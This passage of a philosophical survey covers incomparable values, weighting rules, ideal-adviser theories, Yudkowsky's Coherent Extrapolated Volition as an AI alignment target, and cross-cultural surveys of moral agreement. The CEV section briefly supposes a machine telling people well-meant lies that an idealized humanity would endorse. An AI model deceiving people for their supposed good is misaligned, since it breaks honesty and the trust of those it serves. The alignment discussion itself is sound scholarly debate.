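After paying, she is back where she began with less money. If nobody offers her the original career, further swaps like the first two could make her much worse off. The argument resembles the usual defence of transitivity, in which a person with circular preferences pays for every exchange. But that person prefers each new option to the last, while the clarinettist could just as reasonably refuse the first two swaps.

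Nien-hê Hsieh replies that what makes a career worth choosing also counts against constantly switching. People succeed as musicians by staying with music for years, and those who commit to it often come to care more about it. This reply works well for careers but less well for choices that don't require commitment, such as which painting to hang on the wall.

Broome's reply is more general. Someone who chooses music over law has also chosen it over any worse career in law, so she may not switch to one later unless she repudiates her earlier choice. This amounts to a rule against accepting anything worse than an option you have given up, unless you now think giving it up was a mistake. The rule stops the clarinettist at the first swap. However, it makes what she should do depend on her past. Two people with the same values and the same offer may have to answer differently because one once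 turned down something better.

Chang first argued that when two options are on a par, we can commit ourselves to one and so create a new reason to stick with it. She has since argued that it can be rational to make a series of swaps that leaves us worse off. In a world with no hard cases, she says, there would always be a best career to pursue and a best person to marry, or a tie to settle by tossing a coin. People there could find out what they should do, but they could never decide it for themselves. In our world, people can change direction, even if they end up worse off. Chang thinks this also counts against the vagueness reading. On any precise meaning of "better", if the woman was right to choose music over the first legal career, she was wrong to leave music for a worse legal career.

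This is persuasive when someone changes her mind once, after years in an orchestra, but much less so when she makes all the swaps in an afternoon and learns nothing new between them. Broome's rule gives the better answer in the second case. The exploitation argument therefore shows that a person with gaps in her ranking should keep track of what she has given up, not that the gaps are irrational.

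### Weighing without settled weights

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out methods for decisions that involve several values. In the simplest, one scores each option on each value, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. For an option A and two values, the total is

U(A) = w<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub>(A) + w<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub>(A),

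where the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> add up to 1. Suppose staying gives Joan a score of 1 for her father's company and 0 for her work, the distant post gives her 0 and 1, and the nearby post gives her 0.7 for each. If her father's company has a weight of 0.8, staying wins with 0.8. If the two weights are equal, the nearby post wins with 0.7.

Each weight depends on the range its scale covers, so nobody can say whether family matters more than work without knowing how much of each is at stake. If a score of 0 for work meant giving up nursing altogether, rather than taking a duller job, work would need a higher weight. Adding the scores also assumes that the value of one good doesn't depend on how much of the other the person has.

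Isaac Levi asked what a person should do if she can't decide how to weight her values. London and Mohseni explain that, for Levi, this may happen because she doesn't have time to reconcile them or because there may be no single correct trade-off. They add a third reason, that some moral theories forbid such trade-offs. Kantians, for example, hold that treating people as if they had a price violates their dignity.

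Under Levi's rule, Joan considers every weighting she hasn't ruled out, and an option is admissible if it is best on at least one of them. If several options are admissible, she can use a secondary standard, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. With no weightings ruled out, all three of her options are admissible. But if she is sure that neither value deserves more than 60% of the weight, only the nearby post is admissible, and she can choose it without narrowing the weights further. She wouldn't need weights if she looked more closely at her options and found one that was best on both values.

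Levi's rule is stricter than Sen's standard. Suppose the nearby post scores only 0.4 on each value. Its total is then 0.4 on every weighting, while the better of the other two options always gets at least 0.5, so Levi's rule excludes it. But neither of the others beats it on every weighting, so it isn't definitely worse than either, and Sen's standard allows it. Joan might object that having some of both is worth something in itself, but balance would then be a third value that she should have included.

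The rule also gives a sensible answer to a puzzle about gambles from the philosopher Caspar Hare. One ticket gives you the legal career if a coin lands heads and the musical career if it lands tails, plus $1,000 either way. A second ticket gives you music for heads and law for tails, without the money. The first ticket seems obviously better. But however the coin lands, the career it gives you is not better than the one the second ticket would have given you. Levi's rule selects the first ticket because it has the higher expected total on every weighting, and Hare agrees that we should take it.

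Spizzirri objects that keeping several weightings only postpones the problem, because choosing among the remaining options must involve a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or someone else's judgement. Levi's rule can indeed leave several options open. But even if Joan then tosses a coin, her values have ruled out the other options, so her choice is arbitrary only among those she has no settled reason to reject.

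### What either-or questions hide

Researchers often try to learn people's values by making them choose between two options at a time, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person with several priorities and add up the support for each option separately. She is indifferent if neither option has much support, as when a runaway trolley must hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the trolley will kill either her mother or 1,000 strangers, both options may have strong support, and she is conflicted. Making her pick one option doesn't show whether she is indifferent or conflicted.

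The model also helps to explain the small-improvement argument. In the model, a person is conflicted when both options have strong support and the difference between them is small compared with their combined support. Suppose someone's support is 0.40 for law and 0.42 for music, and she can decide only if the difference is at least a quarter of the combined support, or about 0.2. A pay rise that lifts law to 0.43 reverses the order but leaves her just as torn. Someone whose priorities have definite weights could therefore judge the careers exactly as Raz describes. Flanigan and Si don't claim that she really prefers the option with more support, but the example shows that we can't tell from her judgements alone whether the careers are incomparable.

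Flanigan and Si also studied transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth, and eight did so in at least two choices. One participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would live ten more years and a patient with no dependents who would live twenty more. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. People also hesitate when they want more information, so such signs don't always mean that someone's values conflict.

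In simulations, Flanigan and Si tested what happens if people who are torn answer in some other way, for example by tossing a coin or favouring patients who resemble them. The estimated weights were then wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, decisions based on these weights were nearly as good as the best ones, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39% of the value at stake. Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse that answer to save effort.

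Some priorities don't show up in people's answers. Suppose a woman is dividing two equally useful gifts between her nephew and a stranger, and mainly wants each of them to get one. If someone asks her about each gift separately, she can't apply her wish for equality, because it depends on who gets the other gift. If she also slightly favours her family, she will say "my nephew" both times. A rule based on her answers would give him both gifts, which is close to the worst result by her own standards. More questions of the same kind would not correct the mistake, so Flanigan and Si suggest also asking people directly what their priorities are.

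Joan could make the same mistake about herself. If she decides each evening whether to study or sit with her father, she may choose her father every time, although she wanted to make time for both over the year.

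## Can values be defined by what people would want if they knew more?

If Joan noticed that her evening choices left her no time to study, she would probably start choosing differently. Many philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what they would want under better conditions, such as fuller knowledge, rather than on what they want now. Replacing someone's actual wishes with these corrected ones is called idealization. It is attractive because it can correct mistakes without appealing to values from outside the person.

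### The ideal adviser

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a tourist who feels unwell and has to choose between milk and water. Because he is dehydrated, water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse. According to Atheist Ethicist's *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), a series of blog posts on the paper, the drinks would have these effects whatever Lonnie believes or wants, and he can learn this from experience.

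Railton identifies a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully informed about himself and his situation and made no errors of reasoning. The second "want" is needed because the informed self and the actual self can have reason to want different things. For example, someone who hopes to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self would already know and have no wish to look it up. Philosophers call such accounts ideal-adviser theories because they define a person's good by what the informed self would advise the actual self to want.

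According to Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's collected papers, claims about what the imaginary adviser would want are true because of the actual person's dispositions. Similarly, sugar is soluble because of what it is like now, even if nobody ever puts it in water. What is good for Lonnie may not be good for someone else, but Lonnie can still be wrong about it.

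One objection to basing right and wrong on people's wishes is that a drug could then change what is right. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* considers a pill that makes people think murder is acceptable. It replies that what you mean by "right" when you ask the question depends on the mind you have now, not the one you would have after the pill. Similarly, a pill that changed how many apples you thought were on a table wouldn't change the number of apples. This is a good answer to the pill case, but someone whose upbringing had led them to think murder is acceptable could use the same reasoning to defend it.

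### Can one adviser judge every life?

An adviser who knew everything about Joan's options would have to know what it is like to live each possible life. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this and still reach a single verdict. His objections, which crazy88 and a co-author discuss on the forum LessWrong, rest on two claims. A person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. For example, if Joan spends ten years abroad, she can't then find out what it is like never to have left.

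Sobel therefore considers an adviser who lives the lives one after another, forgets each before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He objects that remembering a life from a changed point of view may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. Joan's idealized self at thirty might also disagree with her idealized self at sixty. Finally, an adviser used to perfection might see Joan's ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

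One reply is to replace the single adviser with a parliament, an idea that crazy88 and the co-author take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Versions of Joan who had started reflecting at different ages and developed in different ways would vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live every life, but none could compare her own life with all the others, and the result would depend on which versions were included.

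In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky suggests that the "better off dead" objection relies on people's tendency to feel a loss roughly twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. An adviser who shared this tendency would see ordinary life as a terrible loss, but one who judged outcomes instead of changes could see improvements to Joan's life as gains. Yudkowsky also doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. This weakens Sobel's case, but someone then has to decide which experiences inform a person and which corrupt them.

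Connie Rosati (1995) doubts that the adviser could speak for the original person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes someone who freely points out friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand the discomfort this causes. But if the actual person lacks empathy, they may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. Rosati also argues that nobody could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity. Anyone changeable enough to do so would have no settled personality on which to base a preference between them.

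Beaulieu (1997) replies that people's ideals are part of what motivates them. A tactless person who wishes they were kinder already has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser. This reply doesn't work for someone who is happy to be tactless. Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's assumption that something can be good for a person only if they are capable of caring about it. But a theory without this assumption loses much of its advantage over objective-list theories in cases like the hermit who finds friendship unrewarding.

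Norlin's own suggestion is more promising. He points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything, so we could ask what a person would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* similarly defends theories based on informed preferences rather than ideal ones. If several well-informed versions of Joan still disagreed about the post abroad, a modest theory could accept that neither life is better for her.

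### Choosing how to reflect

David Enoch asks why someone who thinks that wishes create value should want to correct those wishes. We check a watch's batteries because a slow watch shows the wrong time, but it couldn't be wrong if the time were whatever the watch showed. Lonnie's wish can be corrected because he wants the milk only to feel better, and he is wrong about whether it will work. It is harder to see what mistake idealization corrects when it changes what someone wants for its own sake. Zhuang (2025) argues that for such final goods, Railton's account either is circular or fails to explain why the adviser's wishes should matter to the actual person.

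Different ways of reflecting may also lead to different values. Joan could read philosophy alone for ten years, work in a hospice, or have long talks with everyone who knows her father. Each might leave her with different priorities, even if she made no factual errors. To decide which result defines her good, she must make a value judgement about which kind of reflection to trust.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) concludes that a person can't simply aim to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions. He thinks idealization provides a privileged standard of value only if some strong factual assumptions hold. Otherwise, people can still make ordinary mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to various hypothetical selves.

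Joan could let her present views about reflection decide. She might trust conversation but not hypnosis, for example. Arbital's proposal similarly aims to exclude influences that change our minds without giving us reasons, such as a rotating pattern that hacks the brain. Carlsmith objects that this gives our views about procedures too much authority over our views about everything else. If a procedure Joan had approved implied that her father didn't matter, she could reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies than the world a vastly developed version of himself would like most, because he can at least see the appeal of the puppies.

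His argument is strong against idealization as a definition of value, because a definition has to give an answer in every case. It is weaker against idealization as a practical method. Any sensible way of reflecting would lead Lonnie to conclude that he should drink the water, so he doesn't have to choose one way over another. Where different ways lead to different answers, a practical method can leave the decision to the person.

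### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applies idealization to everyone at once. He wanted to know what aim to give a superintelligent machine, and thought that any list of principles its programmers wrote would leave out most of what people care about. His proposal, usually called CEV, is that the machine should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree.

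His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is really in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B. For harder questions, the machine would build a model of each person's mind and predict how their wishes would change if they:

- *Knew more.* Fred would ask for box B.
- *Thought faster.* Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
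- *Were more the people they wished they were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include it.
- *Had grown up farther together.* The model includes how people influence one another, because nobody develops their values alone in a padded cell.

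The machine would probably not find a single clear answer. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability in what someone would want, such as a 30% chance that Fred would want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

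The machine then looks for coherence, which is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It should also be easier to block an action than to get one approved, and distance from our present selves should weaken a "yes" much more than a "no". Yudkowsky imagines a prediction that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the predictions become too chaotic, the machine should ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

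### A case with three people

Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He expects that however much people learned, nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings. A machine following the proposal should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

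The reason the procedure would hold back is easier to see with a smaller group. Suppose it covers only Joan, her brother and her father, and all three want her father's care home to give him a sleeping pill.

| Question | What they would want | What the procedure does |
|---|---|---|
| Should he take the pill, which will speed up his memory loss? | All three would firmly refuse it if they knew this | Blocks the pill |
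| Should Joan go abroad? | She might go or stay, depending on how her reflection went (spread) | Leaves the decision to her |
| Should the staff tell him that she visited? | He resents lies, but the truth upsets him (muddle) | Leaves the decision to the family |
| Should he have a treatment that would give him a kind of mind none of them can now imagine? | Their far-off future selves would probably approve (distance) | Does not impose it |

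A vote today would give him the pill. The procedure overrules the vote because all three would change their minds after hearing one fact. There is no comparable reason to intervene in the other cases.

If people's wishes failed to cohere even about the paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect that the programmers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. He would let the programmers try again, but not many times. Programmers who needed a dozen attempts would probably end up with a version whose flaws they had failed to notice. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, since someone still has to decide which methods are silly. Yudkowsky admits that the programmers' choices could make a huge difference, and that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

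### Who is included?

Yudkowsky includes every living human and gives the programmers no extra weight. He says that if members of al-Qaeda were building such a machine and feared that their values might be mistaken, he would advise them not to rely on their present opinions and to include the whole world. They would have to give him the same advice, because they could not expect him to include only Muslims.

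He later defended "everyone now alive" as a simple boundary that people could accept without fighting over it. Dead people and nonhuman animals would get no vote of their own, though the living could decide to take their interests into account. A commenter on the Arbital page replies that people would certainly argue about the boundary. The rich might want votes in proportion to their current influence, and others might want to include future generations. The boundary has a good claim to be fair, but it isn't neutral, because equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

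Including everyone is also risky. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of people would remain selfish even after reflection. They might deprive the other 20% of their votes, or let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He still refuses to build in a list of rights, because if he wrote down ten, he would expect at least three to be wrong.

He suggests instead that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the machine. But moral progress can look terrible in advance. In 1800, even most American abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, so a judge from that time might have vetoed the America of 2000.

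On Arbital, he proposes a more elaborate check. The machine would also extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, to see whether they would reject the result for humanity as a whole. If so, it would run the procedure again without the parts of people's extrapolated wills that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. If the contributors would reject this result too, the machine would shut down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it gives a small group a veto that nobody else has, and the overall proposal was meant to avoid giving the builders special privileges.

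### What Yudkowsky later said

Yudkowsky began revising the proposal two days after writing the essay, when he added a note saying he had confused a way of deciding how to shape the future with a description of a nice future to live in. He meant CEV only as a way of deciding. Its main task was to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, and the replacement might not involve extrapolating anyone's wishes. He therefore worried that his rules about agreement would make CEV too hard to replace, and thought a strong enough consensus should be able to rewrite it entirely.

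On Arbital, he says that CEV is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. Even a phrase like "know more" seems complicated and hard to separate from values. He recommends first building an AI for some limited task, and perhaps using CEV for the second AI.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning from Thomas Cederborg about one way of combining people's extrapolated wishes. In Bostrom's original parliament, members negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen member will decide everything. Suppose 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If all the other members would choose heaven, failing to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the 99%, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for being left alone. Yudkowsky agreed that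 this rules out using a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

### Criticism from 2026

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish, but warn that this can become paternalism. They think a system may steer people towards their deeper goals with their permission, but that nobody else should define those goals. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should not claim to know what Fred really wants. But Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a machine that can predict people far better than a friend can. At a medium distance, Fred would not yet agree with what the machine did for him, so by Laukkonen and colleagues' standard it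 would need his permission first.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down" because it still defines the right outcome by what humanity would want, which nobody can discover without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would instead train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's differing values decide only questions that fall within those limits. They regard Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes its own answers against written principles, as an early step in this direction.

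Kazeev and Phan defend these limits by arguing that almost any goal requires accurate information, honest dealings and predictable rules. CEV already assumes accuracy and competence, since it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought better. But it doesn't guarantee honesty. People often do better with an inflated view of their own prospects, so an idealized humanity might approve of some well-meant lies. A machine following CEV would then tell those lies, which Kazeev and Phan would forbid.

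Kazeev and Phan also cite surveys of what people now believe and do. For example, about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. This is good evidence against copying people's present values into a machine, but not against CEV, because parents might change their minds if they understood the harm. The case for an absolute ban on lying is also incomplete. If honesty matters because it helps people achieve their goals, it is unclear why a machine should be honest when a lie would help them more. If honesty matters for its own sake, Kazeev and Phan are relying on a final value and need to defend it as one. Their rule would forbid a machine from falsely telling Joan's father that she had visited, even if he had asked for such lies before his memory began to fail.

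## Would different people come to agree?

Yudkowsky's machine would act only where people's corrected wishes agree, so the less they agree, the less it could do. Philosophers use "convergence" to mean different people arriving at the same values after reflection. Nobody has observed people reflecting under ideal conditions, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropologists and psychologists have measured how far people agree now, and philosophers have argued about whether better information and more thought would bring them closer together.

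### What do all societies praise?

John Locke thought that almost every moral principle had been slighted or condemned by some society. David Hume replied, in effect, that people everywhere had always admired qualities like justice, courage and friendship. To test who was right, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property.

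The researchers used an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent all the world's regions. Coders read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from these reports and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven kinds of behaviour as morally good or bad. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was presented as good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of the Pacific, who reportedly admired people who stole openly for showing that they were not intimidated, though seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

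This is good evidence against Locke, but it is weaker than a score of 961 to one suggests. The coders counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made positive results more likely. Exceptions are also easy to explain under the theory, because a society can condemn cooperation that undermines some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. The study also covered only values that people should share if the theory is right. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also moralize about sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious connection with cooperation.

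In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the research to 256 societies by using a computer to count words. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and searched 9,653 paragraphs about ethics for them. The table gives the share of societies in which each value appeared.

| Value | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60, computer | 196 other societies, computer |
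|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (the computer also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Human coders had identified 138 paragraphs that approved of helping family, but the computer picked out 579, of which only 110 were among the 138. The computer also can't distinguish approval from disapproval. For example, it would count the passage in Matthew's Gospel where Jesus says he has come to set a man against his father as evidence of family values. The larger study therefore shows that people in most societies talk about these matters, but it adds little to the evidence that they approve of the same things.

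Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found several apparent exceptions. The !Kung of southern Africa place no value on fighting, and their heroes are healers. Among the Pashtun of northern Pakistan, adults encourage children to steal from other houses and see a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. In the theft cases, courage or skill seems to have outweighed respect for property, so people may have shared both values but ranked them differently.

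### Sharing values without ranking them alike

Joan and her brother both think that people should look after their parents and use their talents. They disagree because they weigh these values differently. The study of 60 societies could not measure such differences, because it recorded only whether a value was present. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that some societies demanded revenge where others gave it up to keep the peace.

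The philosopher David Wong, commenting on their study, gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with what his father wants. Both cared about family and justice. Wong doubts that there is a single correct way to settle every such conflict.

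Even people who share a value can disagree about what it requires. In an experiment that the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe in another comment, one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. Both could have told an anthropologist that they believed in fairness, but the player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

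Surveys can measure priorities more directly. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, analysed answers from 63 nations, where people had rated dozens of values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). They grouped the values into ten types. In samples of the general population from 13 nations, benevolence, which includes helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, came first on average. Self-direction, or thinking and choosing for oneself, tied for second with universalism, which includes equality and social justice, and power came last. Schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54 gave almost the same order.

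The ratings in most samples closely matched the worldwide average, with a correlation of at least 0.8 in 83% of samples, where 1 would be a perfect match. The main exceptions were the samples of black African teachers and students, who put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Some of these samples also gave less reliable answers, perhaps because many people find it odd to rate abstract words on a numerical scale.

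People can disagree seriously even when their ratings are highly correlated. The average ratings of teachers and students had a correlation of 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten types of value. The scale also doesn't measure how much of one value people would give up for another. Joan and her brother could both give benevolence a 7 and self-direction a 6, and still disagree about whether she should take the job.

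National averages also hide differences between individuals. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of surveys, the largest covering nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. According to *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, they also found that values vary much more within countries than between them. If so, the average Finn and the average Chilean may have similar priorities while two Finns have very different ones. This counts against the idea that culture determines people's values, but it gives no reason to expect neighbours or siblings to agree.

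### Are countries' values getting closer?

The World Values Survey has asked people about their moral, religious and political views since 1981. By 2022 it had questioned 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven rounds, and on 27 of them the national averages moved further apart. The spread of the averages (their standard deviation) grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94% for prostitution and by 61% for euthanasia. It grew by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children.

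Australia and Pakistan are a clear example. When the survey first reached them, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality for children. In the latest round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it was largest on questions about individual freedom. Meanwhile, countries in the same region became more alike. Geographical distance predicted differences in values much better at the end of the period than at the beginning.

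These results are evidence against the idea that trade, travel and the internet will give everyone the same values. But some of the divergence may come from countries moving in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 after 2000, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Both places became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half. Hong Kong might catch up later or settle at a different level, and we can't tell which from the survey. Pakistan is harder to explain this way, because its views on obedience moved in the opposite direction to Australia's.

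The divergence also slowed. The spread on the most divisive questions grew mainly over the first five rounds and then levelled off. In the 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

The World Values Survey began its eighth round in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026. The Greek research organization diaNEOsis has published that round's results for Greece. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in December 2025. Results from single countries can't show whether the gaps are still growing, because that requires comparing many countries from the same round.

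Countries agree closely in Schwartz's surveys but diverge in these, probably because Schwartz asked about abstract values, while many of the questions that divided countries were about particular practices. For example, two people who both put benevolence first can disagree about whether euthanasia is kind.

### How much disagreement is about facts?

Two people may disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. One thinks legalizing it would pressure old people to die, and the other thinks safeguards would prevent this. Joan's brother may likewise want her to stay because he believes their father will decline faster in a care home. If good evidence showed otherwise, the quarrel might end. Those who expect convergence think much moral disagreement is like this, or comes from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out.

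This is surely true of some disagreements, but it is hard to say how many, because surveys seldom ask people which facts their moral views depend on. Moral views can also affect which facts people believe. Someone who already opposes euthanasia, for example, may find reports of abuse easier to believe. In such cases, settling the facts would remove one argument, but the disagreement would remain.

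Thought experiments are a better test because the facts are stipulated. People who accept everything Nozick stipulates about the experience machine still disagree about whether to plug in. Some of them may be making mistakes that nobody has spotted yet, but ignorance about how the machine works can't explain their disagreement.

### Would fully rational people want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that when we say someone has a reason to do something, we mean that they would want themselves to do it if they were fully rational. This resembles Railton's account of a person's good, except that Railton allows ideal advisers to want different things for different people. Smith thinks reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances. If Joan says there is good reason to take the job, she is making a claim about what anyone in her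 position has reason to do. Her position can include her talents and tastes, so her brother might have no reason to take a similar job.

On Smith's view, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that form a coherent and justifiable whole. He concludes that moral reasons of the kind we take ourselves to be talking about exist only if all such people would come to have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

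Smith admits convergence is not guaranteed, but he thinks experience gives some grounds for hope. Moral arguments sometimes produce agreement, as they seem to have done about slavery. We notice current disputes, such as the one over abortion, but tend to overlook the agreement that surrounds them. Where a disagreement seems permanent, it is often because one side relies on an authority and won't examine the question for itself.

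The part of his case that concerns meaning can't show that people would converge, because what people say can presuppose something false, as talk of witches presupposed that some people had magical powers. The part that appeals to experience is more relevant, but agreement can have causes other than argument. Many countries gave up the slave trade under pressure from Britain. It is also unclear why coherence should lead everyone to the same values. Joan and her brother could each have a perfectly coherent set of desires, even if family always comes first in his and not in hers.

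Parfit also hoped for convergence, and feared that lasting disagreement among careful, well-informed people would be evidence that there are no moral truths. In *On What Matters* (2011), he tried to show that three theories that seem to be rivals in fact support the same principles:

- Kantian contractualism: everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for all to accept.
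- Scanlon's contractualism, after the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon: everyone ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- Rule consequentialism: everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best if all accepted them.

Parfit's main step is to argue that the Kantian theory leads to the consequentialist one. He argues that everyone has a strong impartial reason to choose the principles that would make things go best. These principles would place great burdens on some people, but he thinks such burdens are never enough to make choosing the principles irrational. For any significantly worse set of principles, he argues, at least one person would have decisive reason not to choose it. So the only principles that everyone could rationally choose are the ones that would make things go best. After giving a similar argument about Scanlon's theory,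 Parfit concludes that all three schools have been "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

One objection to the argument is that someone whom the best principles would leave to die might well have decisive reason not to choose them. Susan Wolf, in a commentary published with the book, criticizes the argument's aim. She argues that the three traditions respond to different values, and that combining them loses something important in each.

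Parfit's argument shows that theories of right action may have more in common than their defenders thought, but even if it succeeds, people could still disagree about final value, or what makes life worth living. Under the combined theory, we should follow the principles that make things go best, and people disagree about which outcomes are best. A hedonist and an objective list theorist could both accept the theory and still support different principles about experience machines.

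### Does evolution explain the agreement?

The philosopher Sharon Street gave an influential reason to doubt that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, we think we have special reason to care for our children, and ancestors who thought so left more descendants. If we had evolved to live more like lions, males might think it right to kill another male's offspring. If we had evolved like social insects, we might care far more about the community than about ourselves.

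Street then asks moral realists how evolved values are related to the moral truth. If they are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolution to have pushed us towards the truth. Realists could say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but Street thinks this is bad science. We don't need moral truths to explain why caring for children spread, since it helps children survive.

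Reflection can't easily correct for this influence, because people reflect by testing some of their values against others, which evolution has also shaped. Street concludes that what a person has reason to do depends on the values they start with. In a later paper, she imagines a Caligula who wants above all to torture people and makes no mistake about facts or logic, and she accepts that he would have reason to torture. Smith would have to say that this Caligula's desires are somehow irrational, but it is hard to say what is irrational about them.

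Realists have several replies. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who also defend hedonism, argue that evolution doesn't explain why some people come to think that a stranger's good matters as much as their own, so this belief is more likely to come from reason. But people might also reach it by extending an evolved concern for others, so the argument doesn't clearly show that impartial concern has a different source.

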